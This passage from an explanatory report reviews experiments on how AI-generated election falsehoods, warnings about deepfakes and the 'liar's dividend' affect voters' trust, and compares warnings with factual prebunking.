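This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the news story, because it treats a fall in perceived fairness as a fall in voter confidence and relies on answers people gave minutes after reading. But most Americans had already heard about AI fakes, so the estimates leave out any trust they had lost before the experiments.

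### An Australian experiment without published results

A team at the Australian National University has run an experiment that measures trust in election results more directly. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, planned to include about 3,500 Australian adults in an online survey that December. Each participant read about a federal election in an imaginary country and a later investigation into AI-generated political content. The researchers randomly varied three details:

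- whether the electoral commission, independent fact-checkers or a social media platform investigated
- whether false AI-generated information dominated online election content, made up a moderate amount of it, or hardly appeared
- whether hardly any voters, some of them or most of them could recognise political material made with AI

Participants then rated their trust in the investigation's findings, the election outcome and the election's legitimacy on four-point scales. They also answered questions about regulation, satisfaction with democracy, and whether something similar might happen in Australia. The researchers expected trust in the election to be lower when AI falsehoods were common and higher when most voters could recognise them.

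No results from the trial appear to be public. Biddle and colleagues record in its registry entry that it ran from 8 to 19 December 2025, but they list no paper or report. In the conference abstract *AI, Misinformation, and Electoral Integrity*, Sanhueza describes a similar experiment in Australia and Canada but gives no findings.

The design creates 27 versions of the story, each read by about 130 people. Comparing two single versions would reliably detect only differences of 0.35 SD or more. But comparing everyone who read that AI falsehoods dominated with everyone who read that they hardly appeared gives groups of nearly 1,170. That comparison could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.12 SD, enough to pick up an effect like that of the 2018 fraud tweets.

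Biddle and colleagues plan to call a difference meaningful if it reaches 0.3 points on the four-point scale. If the standard deviation (SD) is about 0.9 points, that threshold is 0.33 SD, more than twice the effect of those tweets. A result they describe as too small to matter could therefore still matter for voter confidence.

The experiment has two other limitations. First, every version mentions AI-generated falsehoods, so the results can show whether widespread falsehoods do more harm than rare ones, but not whether mentioning them does any harm. Second, the election is imaginary. A participant who reads that falsehoods dominated it has a sensible reason to trust its outcome less, but may feel no differently about the next Australian election.

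### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Warnings meant to help people reject deepfakes can also make them reject true material. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022).

In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a video of an actor playing a politician who called for a law requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning, placed above the video, that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not label this particular video as fake.

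The warning increased suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and the share of people who thought it was fake rose from 24% to 35%. But the warning also increased suspicion of the real recording, by 0.73 points. The difference between the two increases was not significant, so the warning may have affected both videos equally. There was no sign that it helped people tell them apart.

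The second experiment used a real video from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for a Republican. Ternovski and colleagues showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points, making people's view of his record less accurate.

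These results apply to an alarming message placed directly above a video. Voters usually hear about deepfakes in the news, perhaps days before they watch a relevant video, and the researchers did not test how long the suspicion lasts. They also note that other kinds of instruction may work better, since some studies have found that training helps people tell deepfakes from real videos in certain circumstances.

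Neither experiment measured trust in elections, but disbelief in real videos could weaken some of the best ways of restoring it. Videos from election officials raised confidence in several experiments, and so did statements from politicians who accepted their own side's defeat. A voter who suspects that such a statement is AI-generated can ignore it. Ternovski and colleagues note that in January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake.

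### Politicians who call true reports fake

Politicians can exploit voters' suspicion of AI fakes by dismissing true but embarrassing reports as fake and hoping that voters give them the benefit of the doubt. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about a real political scandal from text or video. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or a deepfake. In some versions he said that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others he tried to rally supporters against his opponents. Other participants read an apology, a plain denial or no response.

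Falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation worked against written reports. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year* (Schiff et al., 2024) reports that in one experiment, 44% of participants who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed.

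Calling the story fake won more support than apologizing or staying silent, and at least as much as simply denying it. If it worked only about as well as a simple denial, deepfakes have added little to a much older tactic.

Politicians' false claims that real scandals were fake mostly failed when the scandal was on video, although in one experiment an appeal to supporters did discredit filmed scandals. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing deepfakes were rarer. Their most recent experiment suggested that false claims of deepfakes may become more effective as people learn more about the technology. If so, public warnings about deepfakes could make it easier for politicians to dismiss real footage.

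Schiff and colleagues measured support for politicians, belief in the scandals and trust in the media, but not confidence in elections. The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media, which is mildly reassuring. But a losing candidate who dismissed real footage of an orderly count might persuade supporters to ignore evidence they may have needed to accept the result, even without making them more distrustful of news in general.

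### Warnings or facts

The argument for warning people about deepfakes is that they are bad at spotting them on their own, as the Utah experiment showed. Ternovski and colleagues' warning made some people more suspicious of a fake, but whether that outweighs the harm of making people doubt real videos depends on how many of the videos they watch are real.

Suppose 1% of political videos are deepfakes, and a warning makes viewers 10 percentage points more likely to think any video is fake. For every 10,000 views, the warning would lead people to reject 10 more deepfakes and 990 more real videos. Failing to spot a fake may do more harm than doubting a real campaign speech, but it would have to do about 99 times as much harm to justify the warning. A warning that helped people tell real videos from fake ones would lead them to reject far fewer real videos for each additional deepfake they rejected.

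Factual prebunking avoids much of this problem because it gives people something true to compare a claim with, while a warning about deepfakes gives them a reason to doubt what they see without helping them decide what to believe. A voter who knows why some registration records contain impossible birth dates can reject a story about 150-year-old voters without deciding whether a video is real. In the American test of prebunking without a warning, the facts raised confidence in the upcoming 2024 election.

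Warnings do not necessarily cancel the benefit of facts. Linegar and colleagues tested AI-written articles that combined the two, and the articles still raised confidence slightly. But those warnings were about people spreading election rumours and did not suggest that any video might be fake.

No study appears to have directly compared how warnings about AI fakes and facts about election security affect voter confidence. If the warning lowers confidence by 0.07 SD, as the experiments on campaign deception suggest, a study would need about 3,200 people in each group to detect the effect.

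Prepared facts are less useful when a fake shows something new, such as a fire at a particular polling station. Officials would then have to say that the video is fake and explain what really happened. Unlike this specific correction, a general warning about fakes may also lead voters to doubt the officials' own footage of the polling station.
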